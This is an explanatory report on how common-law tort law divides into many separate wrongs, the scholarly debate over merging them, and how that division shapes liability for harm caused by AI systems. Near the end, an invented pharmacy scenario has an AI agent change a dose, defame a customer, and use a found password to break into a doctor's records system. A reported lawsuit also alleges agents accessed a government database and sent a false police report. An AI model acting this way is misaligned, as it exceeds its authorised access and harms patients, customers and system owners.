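# Too many torts: how the division of tort law into separate wrongs affects liability for harm caused by AI

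## What a tort is and why the common law has so many

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a surgeon amputates a patient's right leg instead of the left. The surgeon has probably committed a tort, and the patient can ask a court to make the surgeon pay damages. Damages mainly compensate the patient, but the prospect of paying them also gives other surgeons a reason to check. In bad enough cases, a court can add punitive damages as punishment.

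Common-law countries, whose law descends from England's, have dozens of torts, each with its own name and requirements, rather than a single rule for wrongful harm. In France, by contrast, Rudden wrote in *Torticles* (1991), courts base liability on a few broad grounds, such as causing damage deliberately or carelessly, which they derive from provisions of the Civil Code that had hardly changed since 1804. Special statutes cover some matters separately, such as road accidents.

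The division of tort law into separate wrongs matters for AI because one system can cause very different kinds of harm. A chatbot can give a patient dangerous advice about a drug and also falsely tell a stranger that the patient has a criminal record. In the United States, the advice raises questions of negligence or defective products, while the false statement falls under defamation, the tort that protects reputation. The patient would have to prove different things in each case, and some of those requirements vary from state to state because American tort law is mostly state law that judges built up case by case.

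### Causes of action and their elements

To sue, a person needs a legally recognised ground, called a cause of action. Each cause of action has elements, which are facts, and the claimant must prove every one of them to win.

Battery is intentional contact with another person that is harmful or offensive. The claimant has to prove each of these elements but does not have to prove an injury, so someone can sue over being spat on. *Principles of Tort Law*, Mulheron's textbook on English law, puts battery among the torts that mainly protect a right, where a claimant can win without proof of damage.

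Negligence has four elements. If a driver looks at a phone and hits a cyclist, the cyclist must first show that the driver owed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards people in the cyclist's position. This is easy to show between road users. Second, the cyclist must show that the driver breached this duty, since a careful driver would have been watching the road. Third, the cyclist must have suffered a kind of injury that the law compensates, such as broken bones or a bent bicycle. Courts are much less willing to compensate pure economic loss, such as the sales that a nearby shop loses while the police close the street. Fourth, the cyclist must show causation, which means that the injury would not have happened but for the breach and that the connection between them was direct enough to justify liability. The second part usually depends on whether the driver could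 have foreseen an injury of that sort.

Operating on the wrong leg fits both battery and negligence, because the surgeon intends the contact but is careless about which leg to cut. The choice between the two torts can decide the case. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for torts, but it excepts claims arising out of battery and ten other listed wrongs. Rudden cites a 1950s case in which a patient at a veterans' hospital lost because the court classed this mistake as battery. The exception would not have applied if the court had called it negligence. In England, a driver ran over the legs of a sunbather, who sued in trespass after the time limit for negligence had passed. The Court of Appeal held that negligence was the only cause of action for an unintended injury, so the sunbather was too late.

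### Intent, negligence and strict liability

Lawyers usually sort torts by what the claimant has to show about the defendant's conduct or state of mind. Intentional torts require that the defendant acted to bring about a certain result or knew it was practically certain to follow. Negligence requires only that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under strict liability the claimant doesn't have to prove either, so a firm that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the neighbour's cracked walls even if it took every precaution.

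Negligence is the main tort for accidental harm. Sugarman (2000), in *A Century of Change in Personal Injury Law*, traced how American accident law came to be based mostly on fault over the twentieth century, leaving strict liability mainly for one class of product defect and for abnormally dangerous activities like blasting. The standard of liability affects not only who wins but also whether punitive damages are available, how much the claimant's own carelessness counts, whether an employer is liable for the wrong and whether insurance covers it. Kenneth Simons, a law professor who led the drafting of a recent restatement of the intentional torts, listed these consequences among others in a 2020 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

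Simons nevertheless calls the three-way division "a gross oversimplification". A tort has several elements, and each can have its own standard. Trespass to land requires the defendant to have intended to enter the land, but not to have known whose it was, so a hiker who crosses a private field honestly believing it is public has committed the tort. Trespass therefore requires intent for the entry but applies strict liability to the question of whose land it is. Battery similarly requires the defendant to intend the contact, and in some states also to intend harm or offence, but not to know that the other person does not consent. In deceit, the tort of fraud, the defendant must know that a statement is false or be reckless about it, and must intend the claimant to rely on it. The claimant only has to show that the resulting loss happened.

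Defamation is even harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service lists it with the intentional torts. Mulheron treats it as strict liability in England, while Sugarman, in *Rethinking Tort Doctrine* (2002), points out that American constitutional law requires proof of fault. Some of this disagreement reflects a real difference between the two countries' laws. The rest comes from looking for one standard in a tort with several elements. A newspaper, for example, intends to publish its article but may not know that the article is false.

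Ten of the better-known torts give a sense of the range. The right-hand column is simplified, and the details differ between jurisdictions.

| Tort | What it protects | What the claimant must show about the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | The body, against unwanted contact | Intended the contact |
| False imprisonment | Freedom of movement | Intended to confine someone |
| Negligence | Mainly the body and tangible property | Failed to take reasonable care |
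| Trespass to land | Possession of land | Intended to enter the land |
| Conversion | Rights in goods | Intentionally dealt with goods in a way that shut out the person entitled to them |
| Deceit | Mainly money, against lies | Knew the statement was false, or did not care, and intended reliance on it |
| Defamation | Reputation | Published a false and damaging statement, in the US with some degree of fault |
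| Invasion of privacy | Private life | Depends on the kind of invasion |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Peace of mind | Behaved outrageously and intended severe distress |
| Interference with contract | Existing contracts | Intended to disrupt the contract, or turned a blind eye to the risk |

### How the number grew

Estimates of the number of torts vary. Mulheron lists thirty-three for England, including champerty and maintenance, which covered supporting other people's lawsuits and have since been abolished there. Rudden's alphabetical list has about seventy from across the common-law world, including libel, trespass, levying an unlawful market and interference with dead bodies.

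Many of the old divisions began as rules of procedure. In medieval England, a person who wanted to sue in the royal courts needed a writ, a written order in the king's name that started the case. Each kind of complaint had its own writ, with set wording and its own procedure, and a claimant who used the wrong one could lose however strong the case was. Eighteenth-century lawyers gave the example of a log thrown into a road. A person hit by the falling log sued in trespass, but a person who tripped over it afterwards needed a different writ, "trespass on the case", because the injury was indirect. England abolished these forms of action in 1873, and American states had begun to do the same a generation earlier. But the causes of action survived, and lawyers kept using the old names for convenience.

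Until then hardly anyone had treated torts as one subject. Harvard Law School first taught a course on it in 1870. A year later Oliver Wendell Holmes, the future Supreme Court justice, reviewed the course's textbook and concluded that "Torts is not a proper subject for a law book". White (2014), in *The Emergence and Doctrinal Development of Tort Law, 1870–1930*, explains that Holmes could find nothing the wrongs in the book had in common except that they were neither crimes nor breaches of contract. Within a decade, according to Abraham and White, in *Conceptualizing Tort Law*, Holmes had changed his mind and organised the field around standards of conduct, and today's scheme of intent, negligence and strict liability follows his approach. The scheme gave teachers a way to arrange the old torts without merging them.

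Judges meanwhile kept creating new torts. In 1905 the Supreme Court of Georgia let a man sue over the publication of his picture without his consent. In 1920 Louisiana's highest court made a group of practical jokers pay for the distress they had caused, without naming the wrong. Decisions like these developed into the torts of invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to Abraham and White (2019), in *Torts Without Names, New Torts, and the Future of Liability*, new torts tend to emerge when the public has come to regard some conduct as seriously wrong and courts can define the wrong and value the damage in money. It also helps if no other body of law already deals with the problem and if there are enough cases worth a lawyer's time.

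According to Abraham and White, no court had adopted a new named tort for nearly a century. The law still changed during that time, but much of the growth happened within negligence. When courts first held landlords liable for failing to keep criminals out of their buildings, they described the change as a new duty of care. Abraham and White think it was in substance a new tort. If they are right, counting named torts understates the number of separate rules.

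The standard American list of torts is the Restatement of Torts. Restatements are organised statements of common-law rules, written by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, practising lawyers and academics. They do not bind courts, but they are influential. By the Institute's own count, US courts have cited the torts volumes more than 88,000 times. The first Restatement appeared in the 1930s, and the Institute finished approving the Restatement (Second) in 1977. Sugarman's complaint that there are simply too many torts is about the list in this second version, which he calls a "laundry list" and goes through across its four volumes. The first volume covers battery, assault (putting someone in fear of imminent contact) and false imprisonment, and the second covers negligence. The third covers misrepresentation, defamation, invasion of privacy and unjustifiable litigation.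 The fourth covers nuisance (which protects the use and enjoyment of land) and interference with contracts, with water use and with dead bodies.

A third Restatement has been coming out in instalments since the late 1990s and will eventually replace the second altogether. So far it has not shortened the list. In April 2026 the American Law Institute released the instalment on battery, assault and false imprisonment. It includes "purposeful infliction of bodily harm", which Simons, quoted in Morinigo's *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available*, calls a newly named tort. It covers people who set out to injure someone without touching them. Simons's example is a prison guard who turns off the heat in a cell to make the inmate sick.

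### Products liability

Products liability, a relatively recent branch of tort law that matters a great deal for AI, makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. It took its modern American form after 1964, when the Institute adopted section 402A of the Restatement (Second). The claimant has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective then, and that the defect caused an injury. The claimant can sue any business in the chain of supply.

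Courts distinguish three kinds of defect. A kettle whose handle falls off because a factory worker left out a screw has a manufacturing defect, meaning that it departs from its own design. If the handle on every kettle of that model grows too hot to hold, and the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, the kettle has a design defect. A product has a warning defect if its maker fails to give adequate instructions or to warn of a danger that buyers would not notice themselves.

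Product liability is only partly strict, though textbook summaries often describe all of it that way. For a manufacturing defect, the maker's care is irrelevant. For design and warnings, as Sugarman observes, most American states in effect apply the negligence standard, because the claimant has to show that the maker should reasonably have done something different. So the kind of defect matters as much as the name of the tort, and with AI there is a prior dispute over whether the system counts as a product.

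### The people behind an AI system

Several parties usually handle an AI system before it harms anyone. The developer builds the model or system, the deployer puts it to work in a business or service, and the user gives it instructions. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent, a system that takes actions over several steps with little supervision, to plan and book a trip. One company may have trained the underlying language model, a second may have built the booking agent on top of it, and a travel site may offer the agent to its customers. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, separate the model provider from the agent provider for this reason. This report treats both as developers. One company can also fill every role except the user's.

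The type of claim depends on the defendant's role. A developer looks most like a manufacturer, which suggests products liability. A deployer or user who hands a task to an agent looks more like an employer. Employers can be negligent in choosing or supervising workers, and they also bear vicarious liability, which is liability for wrongs that employees commit in the course of the job. Gabison and Xian consider both routes for AI agents. The injured person may have no contract with any of these parties and so have only tort law to rely on.

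A person injured by an AI system cannot sue the system. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) surveyed the law and found that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. A company, by contrast, can own property and pay damages because legislation has made it a legal person. Some old American cases, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, name objects as parties, but they settled who was entitled to the objects and did not hold them responsible for anything. When an object, including software, does harm, courts trace the harm to a person, for example through the rules on defective products or the strict liability of people who keep animals. If a tort requires intent or knowledge, the claimant has to show that a human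 being or company involved had it, however purposeful the system's behaviour looked.

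## Sugarman's case against many torts, and the replies

Stephen Sugarman, who taught law at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Rethinking Tort Doctrine* (2002) as a tribute to Gary Schwartz, a UCLA professor who had died the year before while drafting part of the third Restatement. Schwartz was trying to replace many scattered sections on accidental injuries to people and property with a few general principles. Sugarman wanted to do the same for all of tort law, and he sketched a fourth Restatement that did so.

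The article does not discuss AI, so anyone who applies its argument to AI is extending it. Sugarman does not appear to have written about AI later either. *Stephen Sugarman and the World of Responsibility for Injurious Conduct* surveys his interests, which included no-fault compensation and social insurance. He died in December 2021, according to *Stephen D. Sugarman*, a memorial notice from the University of California Academic Senate. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost a year later.

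### Three costs of having many torts

Sugarman's first objection is that separate torts use different terms for much the same idea. Someone sued for battery can answer that the claimant consented. Someone sued for negligence can sometimes answer that the claimant "assumed the risk", meaning roughly that the claimant knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. Sugarman thinks both terms usually stand in for a different idea, such as that the defendant did nothing wrong. For example, when a stray ball hits a baseball fan, courts sometimes say that the fan assumed the risk, but the real point is that a stadium owner can reasonably leave some seats without a protective screen.

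Second, courts decide similar problems differently, perhaps without noticing, because they look at one tort at a time. Suppose a man starts a fight, and the person he attacks hits back much harder than necessary and injures him. In a negligence case, a court would usually reduce a claimant's damages to reflect his own share of the fault. The second Restatement rules this out for battery, so the man who started the fight can recover in full. Sugarman saw no good reason for the difference, and some courts had already begun to reduce damages in such cases.

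Kenneth Simons, who defends separate torts, offers even better evidence on this point in *The Role of Tort Theory in the Third Restatement of Torts* (2024). He compares three torts by whether the victim has to notice the wrong while it is happening. If someone throws a stone that misses, and the target only learns of it afterwards, there is no assault. If a manager locks the office door during a meeting and unlocks it before the employee finds out, there is usually no false imprisonment. But a man who gropes a sleeping passenger on the subway has committed battery, even if the passenger only learns of it later from a friend. Simons doubts that courts starting afresh would choose this "hodgepodge". The assault rule at least makes sense, because assault consists of making someone expect a blow. It's harder to see why the victim usually has to be aware of the wrong at the time for false imprisonment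 but not for battery.

Sugarman's third objection is that judges faced with a new problem look for analogies within the same tort. Doctors, manufacturers and landowners all have duties to warn people of dangers, but lawyers study these duties separately, as informed consent, product warnings and occupiers' liability. Sugarman would treat them as one duty to disclose risks that varies with the defendant's social role. Patients rely on doctors for advice, so a doctor should also describe the alternative treatments. A manufacturer should warn of hidden dangers that it knew about or could reasonably have discovered, while someone who has friends to dinner perhaps need only mention the ones they know about. The defendant's role also helps to decide whether a warning is enough. A supermarket can't leave broken glass in the aisle and put up a sign, but a homeowner may only need to warn a guest about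 a broken stair.

Sugarman supports all this with examples rather than a count of cases. The examples show that the inconsistencies exist, but not how often they lead a court to a worse result.

### The four divisions

Sugarman would let a claimant win only if the defendant was at fault or the injury belongs to one of a few special classes for which the defendant should pay even without fault. These two grounds make up the first two divisions of the imagined Restatement, and the other two divisions cover defences and remedies.

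The fault division would contain most of tort law, including ordinary negligence, complaints about a product's design or warnings, and most of the intentional torts. The claimant would have to show that the defendant unreasonably failed to say or do something that would have prevented the injury. Battery and defamation would no longer be separate torts, and intentional and negligent infliction of emotional distress would become two examples of the same wrong.

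The strict liability division would cover three main groups of cases: abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, products with manufacturing defects, and employers' vicarious liability. Different Restatement projects currently cover these groups, which makes it hard to see what they have in common.

Defendants could raise three kinds of defence. Damages would fall if the victim had also been careless. A defendant would escape liability if the injury was not fairly part of the risk the defendant took. Judges could also refuse claims for policy reasons, even where the defendant was at fault. Sugarman lists nine such reasons, including a flood of small claims, liability so heavy that it would deprive the public of essential services, and the protection of free speech. Protecting free speech is why a public figure in the United States cannot sue a newspaper for a merely careless falsehood.

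The remedies division would cover damages, including punitive damages for grave wrongdoing, so malice would still matter, but mainly to how much the defendant pays.

This scheme would remove many named torts, but much of what now separates them would reappear among the policy defences. The advantage is that a court would have to state its reason for refusing a claim, which others could then check. For example, New York's highest court limited an electricity company's liability for a blackout in New York City, apparently because it feared crushing claims. Sugarman thinks it unlikely that such lawsuits would have endangered the power supply.

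### Boxers, bank guards, a shopper and a ship

Four examples test whether asking about reasonableness works better than asking about the elements of each tort.

Lawyers usually say that a boxer can't sue over a punch because each boxer consents to the other's blows. Sugarman finds this odd, since both are trying to avoid being hit. In his view the claim fails because punching is reasonable in a boxing match, just as it is reasonable to tap a stranger on the shoulder to ask the time. But the punch is reasonable only because the other boxer agreed to fight, so a court would still have to consider consent.

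The change could matter more in a hospital. Simons (2022), in *Justifying and Categorizing Tort Doctrines*, points out that doctors must respect a patient's refusal of treatment even when the reason is idiosyncratic and the treatment would help. If the test were whether the doctor behaved reasonably, a doctor who ignored the refusal could argue that doing so was reasonable. Sugarman could reply that overriding a competent patient is always unreasonable, but that would bring back the consent rule under another name.

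The other three examples support Sugarman's argument better. In the first, bank guards exchange fire with robbers and, without being careless, hit a bystander. Because the guards meant to shoot someone, the case looks like battery, and the second Restatement clears them only by bringing in the reasonableness of their conduct. In Sugarman's fault division, they win immediately because they did nothing wrong.

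In another example, a shop briefly detains a customer it reasonably suspects of theft, but the customer is innocent. Traditionally this was false imprisonment, and the shop's honest mistake was no excuse. Some courts and many state legislatures have since made an exception for shops. Under the fault division, no exception would be needed.

The last example is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1910. During a violent storm, a ship stayed tied to someone else's dock and battered it. The court accepted that the shipowner was entitled to keep the ship there to save it, so this was not a trespass. But it still made the shipowner pay for the damage.

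In all three cases the defendant acted reasonably to protect itself or its property and harmed an innocent party, yet only the dock owner gets compensation. Sugarman was troubled that the dock owner was a business while the bystander and the shopper were ordinary citizens. One possible answer is that the shipowner knowingly used the dock to save the ship, whereas the guards did not choose to hit the bystander. That would explain the bystander's case but not the shopper's, since the shop detained the shopper on purpose. This comparison is the strongest part of the article because it shows a real conflict in the law. The conflict is hard to see at present because the cases come under three different headings, and a judge dealing with one has little reason to look at the others.

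Sugarman leaves open whether all three victims might deserve compensation under strict liability or none of them might. To decide, he would ask whether people have a special expectation that the defendant will pay. He thinks such expectations explain the existing groups too. People expect packaged goods to be safe and businesses to answer for their employees, and they don't expect a firm to bring explosives to a place where nobody normally uses them. The usual economic arguments for strict liability don't convince him, because they would apply equally to services such as air travel, where the law requires proof of fault.

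He admits that the idea of social expectations is "conclusory", and it is the weakest part of the scheme. It doesn't settle his own hard cases, since he suggests that people might see the bystander's wound as either a violated expectation or bad luck. Expectations also depend partly on existing law, and people may not have settled expectations about who should pay when a product or activity is new.

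### Merging the dignitary torts

Sugarman returned to the subject in 2017, proposing to merge negligence with battery that causes physical harm. In *Re-imagining the Dignitary Torts* (2021), he and Caitlin Boucher argue that offensive battery, assault, false imprisonment, defamation, invasion of privacy, intentional infliction of emotional distress, abuse of legal process and some nuisances are all attacks on the victim's dignity. They would replace them with one tort. A claimant would have to show wrongful conduct that was highly offensive and caused more than minor harm. The claimant would not have to prove intent, only that the defendant should have known the conduct would cause such harm.

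Most American states already use this threshold for invasions of privacy, so the merger would mainly affect the other torts.

| Tort | What the claimant must show now | Effect of the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive battery | An offensive touching, even if it did little harm | Narrower, because minor touchings would no longer count |
| False imprisonment | Intentional confinement, even if it did little harm | Narrower for trivial confinements, wider for careless ones |
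| Invasion of privacy | In most states, highly offensive conduct | Little change to the threshold |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Extreme and outrageous conduct, and severe distress | Wider, because highly offensive conduct and more than minor harm would be enough |

Victims of verbal abuse would benefit most clearly. Someone whose colleague keeps making sexual insults may have no claim today, because nobody touched or confined them and a court may not find the insults outrageous enough. People who can now sue over a brief unwanted touch that upset them only slightly would be among those who lose out. Sugarman and Boucher think this is a better balance. They also argue that requiring touching or confinement makes less sense now that people interact so much online. Neither of Sugarman's two articles comes closer than this to the problems of AI.

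An American case shows why the touching requirement can seem arbitrary. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel*, a white restaurant manager snatched a plate from a Black customer's hand while throwing him out because of his race. In a 2018 review for Jotwell, the tort scholar Gregory Keating explains that the snatching counted as an offensive battery because it expressed contempt and asserted racial superiority. If the manager had only shouted, the insult would have been much the same, but there would have been no battery because there would have been no contact.

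### Whether separate causes of action are inevitable

A similar attempt had already failed in the 1920s. Francis Bohlen, who wrote most of the first Restatement, planned to sort torts by the right infringed and then by the standard of conduct. Under the right to freedom from bodily harm, for example, he would have set out rules for intentional, negligent and, in a few cases, faultless injury. The published Restatement follows this plan only in places. Abraham and White suspect, according to Simons's 2020 Jotwell review of their article, that Bohlen gave up after drafting the material on negligence and some other torts, perhaps because he decided that the plan couldn't be carried out. Abraham and White show that later Restatements, textbooks and treatises largely kept the fragmented arrangement.

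Abraham and White give three reasons why the division of tort law into separate wrongs has lasted. First, theories of what tort law is for, such as economic efficiency, are too abstract for a court to use in deciding which harms should count. Second, practising lawyers can manage perfectly well with a list of torts. The third and most ambitious reason is that people agree that the law should compensate some harms but not others, and that the importance of blame depends on the kind of harm. As long as they do, Abraham and White argue, it is inevitable that the law will have "something like the forms of action", meaning separate claims with their own compulsory elements.

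The reasons given don't fully support this conclusion. A legal system needs different rules for different harms, but it can put them inside a single tort. Negligence, for example, already limits claims for financial loss more strictly than claims for broken bones. A legal system can also have far fewer torts. Oliphant (2017), in *Rationalising Tort Law for the Twenty-First Century*, counts about eight causes of action in the German Civil Code. Bohlen's failure doesn't prove much either, since nobody knows for certain why he gave up.

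Abraham and White make a related argument in *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts*. They observe that courts and scholars have said surprisingly little about what dignity means in tort law, and they blame this partly on the common law's method. Judges have to protect dignity "cause-of-action by cause-of-action" and can't derive rules from a general idea of it.

Keating gives a good reply in a review, pointing out that common-law judges have made broad changes to tort law before, so their method can't be what prevents a general tort of dignity. In the late nineteenth century, judges and scholars turned negligence from a state of mind, with which people could commit various torts, into a general principle of liability for accidents. In the mid-twentieth century, judges extended products liability into an area that contract law had dominated. Keating suspects that the difficulty is the idea of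 dignity itself, which can mean the respect due to someone's rank or the equal worth of every person. The existing torts reflect both meanings. This is a problem for Sugarman and Boucher too, because their single tort would depend on a word with conflicting meanings.

Nora Engstrom and Michael Green, who have also drafted parts of the third Restatement, doubt that tort law has any underlying order. In *Tort Theory and Restatements* (2022), they compare it to a soup made from whatever was in the kitchen, because public policy, political compromise and chance have all shaped it.

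Insurance is one of the ingredients they describe, and it affects how much a merger could achieve. Liability policies usually cover accidents and exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. So unless the defendant is rich, the claimant's lawyer has a reason to call the wrong negligence. In *Boyles v. Kerr*, a Texas case from 1993, for example, the claimant alleged negligence against a man who had secretly taped the two of them having sex and shown the tapes to others. This incentive is partly why there are few modern cases on intentional torts. In 45 large urban counties in 1992, courts disposed of 10,879 intentional tort cases, compared with 227,515 cases about car accidents. Merging the torts would not remove the incentive, because the insurance exclusion depends on what the defendant expected or intended.

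### Simons's defence of separate wrongs

Simons led the drafting of the new rules on intentional torts, so he is partly defending his own work. He accepts much of the criticism, agreeing that the torts developed separately, that some differences between them are arbitrary, and that there are gaps. He also thinks it is worth considering whether careless confinement should be a tort.

Simons disagrees with Abraham and White about whether a principled system has to be simple. In his view, wrongs differ because the rights behind them differ. Battery protects a person's choice about who may touch them, false imprisonment protects the choice of where to go, and the privacy torts protect the choice of who may intrude. A legal system can recognise several such principles and combine them sensibly. This answers the objection that a long list of torts must be unprincipled, but it doesn't justify any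 particular list. Each difference between two torts still needs a reason, and by his own account the rules on awareness don't have a good one.

Simons has more specific objections to a single dignitary tort. He argues that maliciously prosecuting someone and spying on them in the bath are different wrongs, and that the elements of each tort direct a jury to what makes the conduct wrong. He also thinks that "dignity" adds nothing to the proposal, because Sugarman and Boucher use it so broadly that it means a right not to suffer any non-physical injury for which tort law ought to provide a remedy. If such a general formula is enough for dignity, he asks, why not replace all of tort law, or even contract and property law, with a rule against wrongfully harming other people?

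The hardest objection to answer concerns the distinctions that Sugarman and Boucher want to keep. They say a court could consider whether the victim consented, and whether the defendant acted in self-defence or knew of a special sensitivity. For example, locking someone in a bathroom for five minutes might not normally be highly offensive, but it could be if the defendant knew the victim was claustrophobic. Simons asks whether juries may or must consider such facts. If juries may ignore them, two juries could decide identical cases differently, and one kind of inconsistency would replace another. If juries must consider them, the new tort would have to specify them and would soon be about as complicated as the old ones.

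Juries in negligence cases apply a vague standard, reasonable care, and Simons concedes that such standards are sometimes acceptable. However, most jurors have some idea of how a careful driver behaves, while they are likely to disagree more about what is highly offensive. But juries already have to decide under the present torts whether a touching was offensive or an insult outrageous, so keeping those torts separate doesn't avoid the problem.

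The drafting of the third Restatement shows how hard it is to keep general standards out. The drafters wanted to make a defendant liable for a touching that the defendant knew the victim would find highly offensive, even if most people would not. One example was a caterer who serves pork to a wedding guest, knowing that the guest's religion forbids it. After two long debates, the American Law Institute accepted only a narrower rule, which requires the defendant to have acted mainly to offend. Its members preferred to decide cases like the caterer's by a flexible test of what would offend a reasonable person.

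Simons and the Institute have nevertheless moved away from Sugarman on consent. Courts often say that people give "implied consent" to ordinary contact. The new Restatement divides this into actual consent, apparent consent, an emergency rule and presumed consent. Apparent consent applies when the defendant reasonably but wrongly believed that the other person agreed. The emergency rule lets doctors treat an unconscious patient. Presumed consent covers contact that social norms permit, such as a tap on the shoulder, unless there is reason to think the person would object.

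These categories make it clear what each defendant has to show, unlike a test of whether he acted reasonably. But they don't cover every case. A passenger on a crowded bus may insist that nobody touch him, even though new passengers can't get on without touching him. They don't have his consent, but the Restatement denies him a claim because the contact is "clearly socially justifiable", which is very close to Sugarman's explanation.

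### Information costs

In *Modularity and Morality in the Law of Torts* (2011), Henry Smith, a Harvard professor best known for work on property law, offers a different reason for keeping torts separate, though he does not discuss Sugarman's article. He notes that many legal duties apply between strangers. These duties have to be easy to learn and follow, because a person can't find out much about everyone they might affect.

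Property law limits how much people need to know by attaching duties to things. Someone walking through a car park knows not to take or damage the cars. They don't need to know who owns each one, what the owner uses it for or whether a bank has a claim on it. Property law also has a fixed list of forms of ownership, which courts seldom add to. Tort law has no such list, and judges have invented new torts, which at first seems likely to cause confusion.

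Smith's explanation is that tort law is modular. A modular system is divided into parts whose components affect one another heavily but have little effect on the other parts. The pieces of a car's fuel injector, for example, interact constantly with one another but very little with the brakes, so a mechanic can work on the injector while mostly ignoring the brakes. Similarly, a court hearing a trespass claim can focus on whether someone crossed a boundary and ignore most other facts about the two parties. Smith adds that the simplest tort duties follow everyday morality, so people can obey them without studying law.

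Sugarman complains that judges work on one tort "with blinders on". Smith's theory suggests that this narrow focus saves effort. If judges had to consider every similar problem elsewhere in tort law, cases would take longer, and a change in one area could have unexpected effects in another.

The theory gives a good reason to be careful about replacing a clear rule with a general test of reasonableness, but it is less helpful in deciding how many torts there should be. Negligence, the central tort, is open-ended, as Smith acknowledges. He notes that courts rarely do the full cost-benefit analysis that some theorists read into it, but that means a broad tort can also be workable. Saving information also doesn't explain why assault, false imprisonment and battery should have different rules about awareness, because a person deciding how to behave doesn't need to know those rules and a lawyer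 has to learn all of them.

### Keeping only the torts that negligence cannot replace

Ken Oliphant, a British tort scholar, also wants law that ordinary people can understand, but he thinks the number of torts makes this harder. He suggests several additions to Rudden's list of about seventy, such as harassment and breaches of European competition law, and asks whether anyone needs so many. His article makes three proposals.

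The first is to start with negligence and keep another tort only if there is a good reason. Oliphant accepts four reasons. Some activities call for strict liability. The law protects some interests, especially financial ones, mainly against deliberate harm. Some torts compensate for distress or loss of reputation, which negligence generally does not. Some conflicts need detailed rules. For example, neighbours arguing about noise need to know how the character of the area affects their rights, and a journalist needs clearer protection than a court's later decision on whether the article was reasonable.

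Oliphant gives battery, false imprisonment, defamation and nuisance as examples of torts that pass this test, so the torts removed would mostly be less familiar ones, though he doesn't say which. But his test puts the burden of argument in a sensible place, and it avoids the main difficulty with the single dignitary tort, because each surviving tort could keep its own elements.

Oliphant's second proposal is to separate compensation from the protection of rights. In *Fowler v. Hollins* (1875), a swindler obtained cotton by fraud and sold it to a broker, who knew nothing of the fraud and passed it on to a client for a small commission. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the broker liable to the original owner for conversion. Oliphant thinks such results come from using one tort both to protect property and to compensate for loss. English law has no simple claim for the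 return of one's property, so owners have to rely on conversion, and its strict liability then also applies to damages. He would let owners get court orders to protect their property without proving a tort, and would normally require fault before anyone had to pay for a loss.

Trespass to land causes similar trouble. If a delivery driver carelessly or innocently leaves a parcel at the wrong house and the householder trips over it, the householder may be able to recover for trespass without proving negligence. A visitor who trips over the same parcel has to prove negligence. This is a clear example of the inconsistency Sugarman complained about. The remedy here is to limit what trespass covers, without merging it with another tort.

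The third proposal concerns the duty of care. When workmen digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory, English lawyers say the workmen owe the factory a duty not to damage its property but no duty to protect its other profits. Oliphant points out that this distinction makes no sense as advice to the workmen, who have to take the same care either way. He would say instead that everyone has one general duty to take care, and then ask which losses it is meant to protect against. The factory would still not recover its purely financial losses, but the law would be easier to explain.

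In the United States, Bublick (2009) suggested a similar compromise for the third Restatement. One chapter would have covered intentional physical harm to people, with a list of exceptions that judges could add to. Other chapters would have covered emotional harm, and a later project might have put negligent emotional harm alongside injuries to dignity. The American Law Institute instead kept battery, assault and false imprisonment as separate torts.

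## Matching each harm to a tort

A person harmed by an AI system today has to rely on existing torts. The first step is to identify the harm and the torts that protect against it. For a broken arm, these may be negligence or products liability, and for a ruined reputation, defamation. This is simple when one victim has one kind of loss, but an AI agent with access to several systems can quickly cause several kinds.

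### An invented incident at a pharmacy

In a hypothetical incident in California, a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent, built on another company's language model, to process prescriptions. While trying to clear a backlog, the agent causes four losses that total $350,000. It changes a dose, and the patient who takes the medicine suffers an injury that costs $200,000. It falsely tells another pharmacy that a named customer forges prescriptions, which does $50,000 of damage to the customer. It uses a password it found to enter a doctor's records system, which the doctor then has to repair for $10,000. While the system is down, a laboratory that depends on it loses $90,000 of business.

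Events like some of these have already led to litigation. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They allege, among other things, that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

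Each of the four victims in the invented incident would begin with a claim for a different tort. The deadlines below are the usual ones under California law, but a court may count them from a later date if the victim could not have known about the harm.

| Loss | Available torts | Fault the claimant must show | Main defence | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's injury, $200,000 | Negligence; products liability | Lack of reasonable care, or a defect in the product | Something else caused the injury; the model is not a product | Two years, sometimes one |
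| Customer's reputation, $50,000 | Defamation | At least carelessness about the truth | The two pharmacies had a common interest in the message | One year |
| Doctor's records system, $10,000 | Trespass to chattels; perhaps negligence | Intentional interference, or lack of reasonable care | Nobody intended the entry | Three years |
| Laboratory's lost business, $90,000 | Negligence; interference with contract | Lack of reasonable care, or intent to disrupt a contract | No duty to prevent purely financial loss | Two years |

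The patient has the widest choice of claims. The chain may have been negligent in letting the agent change doses without a pharmacist's check, and the model company may have supplied a defective product. The two claims can have different deadlines. California normally allows two years for a personal injury claim, but only one year for professional negligence by a health care provider, counted from when the patient discovered the injury or should have. If a court treated the chain's mistake as professional negligence, a patient who sued after eighteen months could be too late to sue the chain but still in time to sue the model company.

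For the customer, only defamation fits well. Negligence generally doesn't compensate for a lost reputation. One branch of invasion of privacy covers false impressions, but it requires wide publicity, and the agent told only one pharmacy. However, California protects messages between people with a common interest, such as pharmacies warning each other about forged prescriptions, from defamation claims. The protection disappears if the sender acted with malice, meaning ill will or reckless disregard for the truth. A customer who can prove only that the chain was careless may therefore lose.

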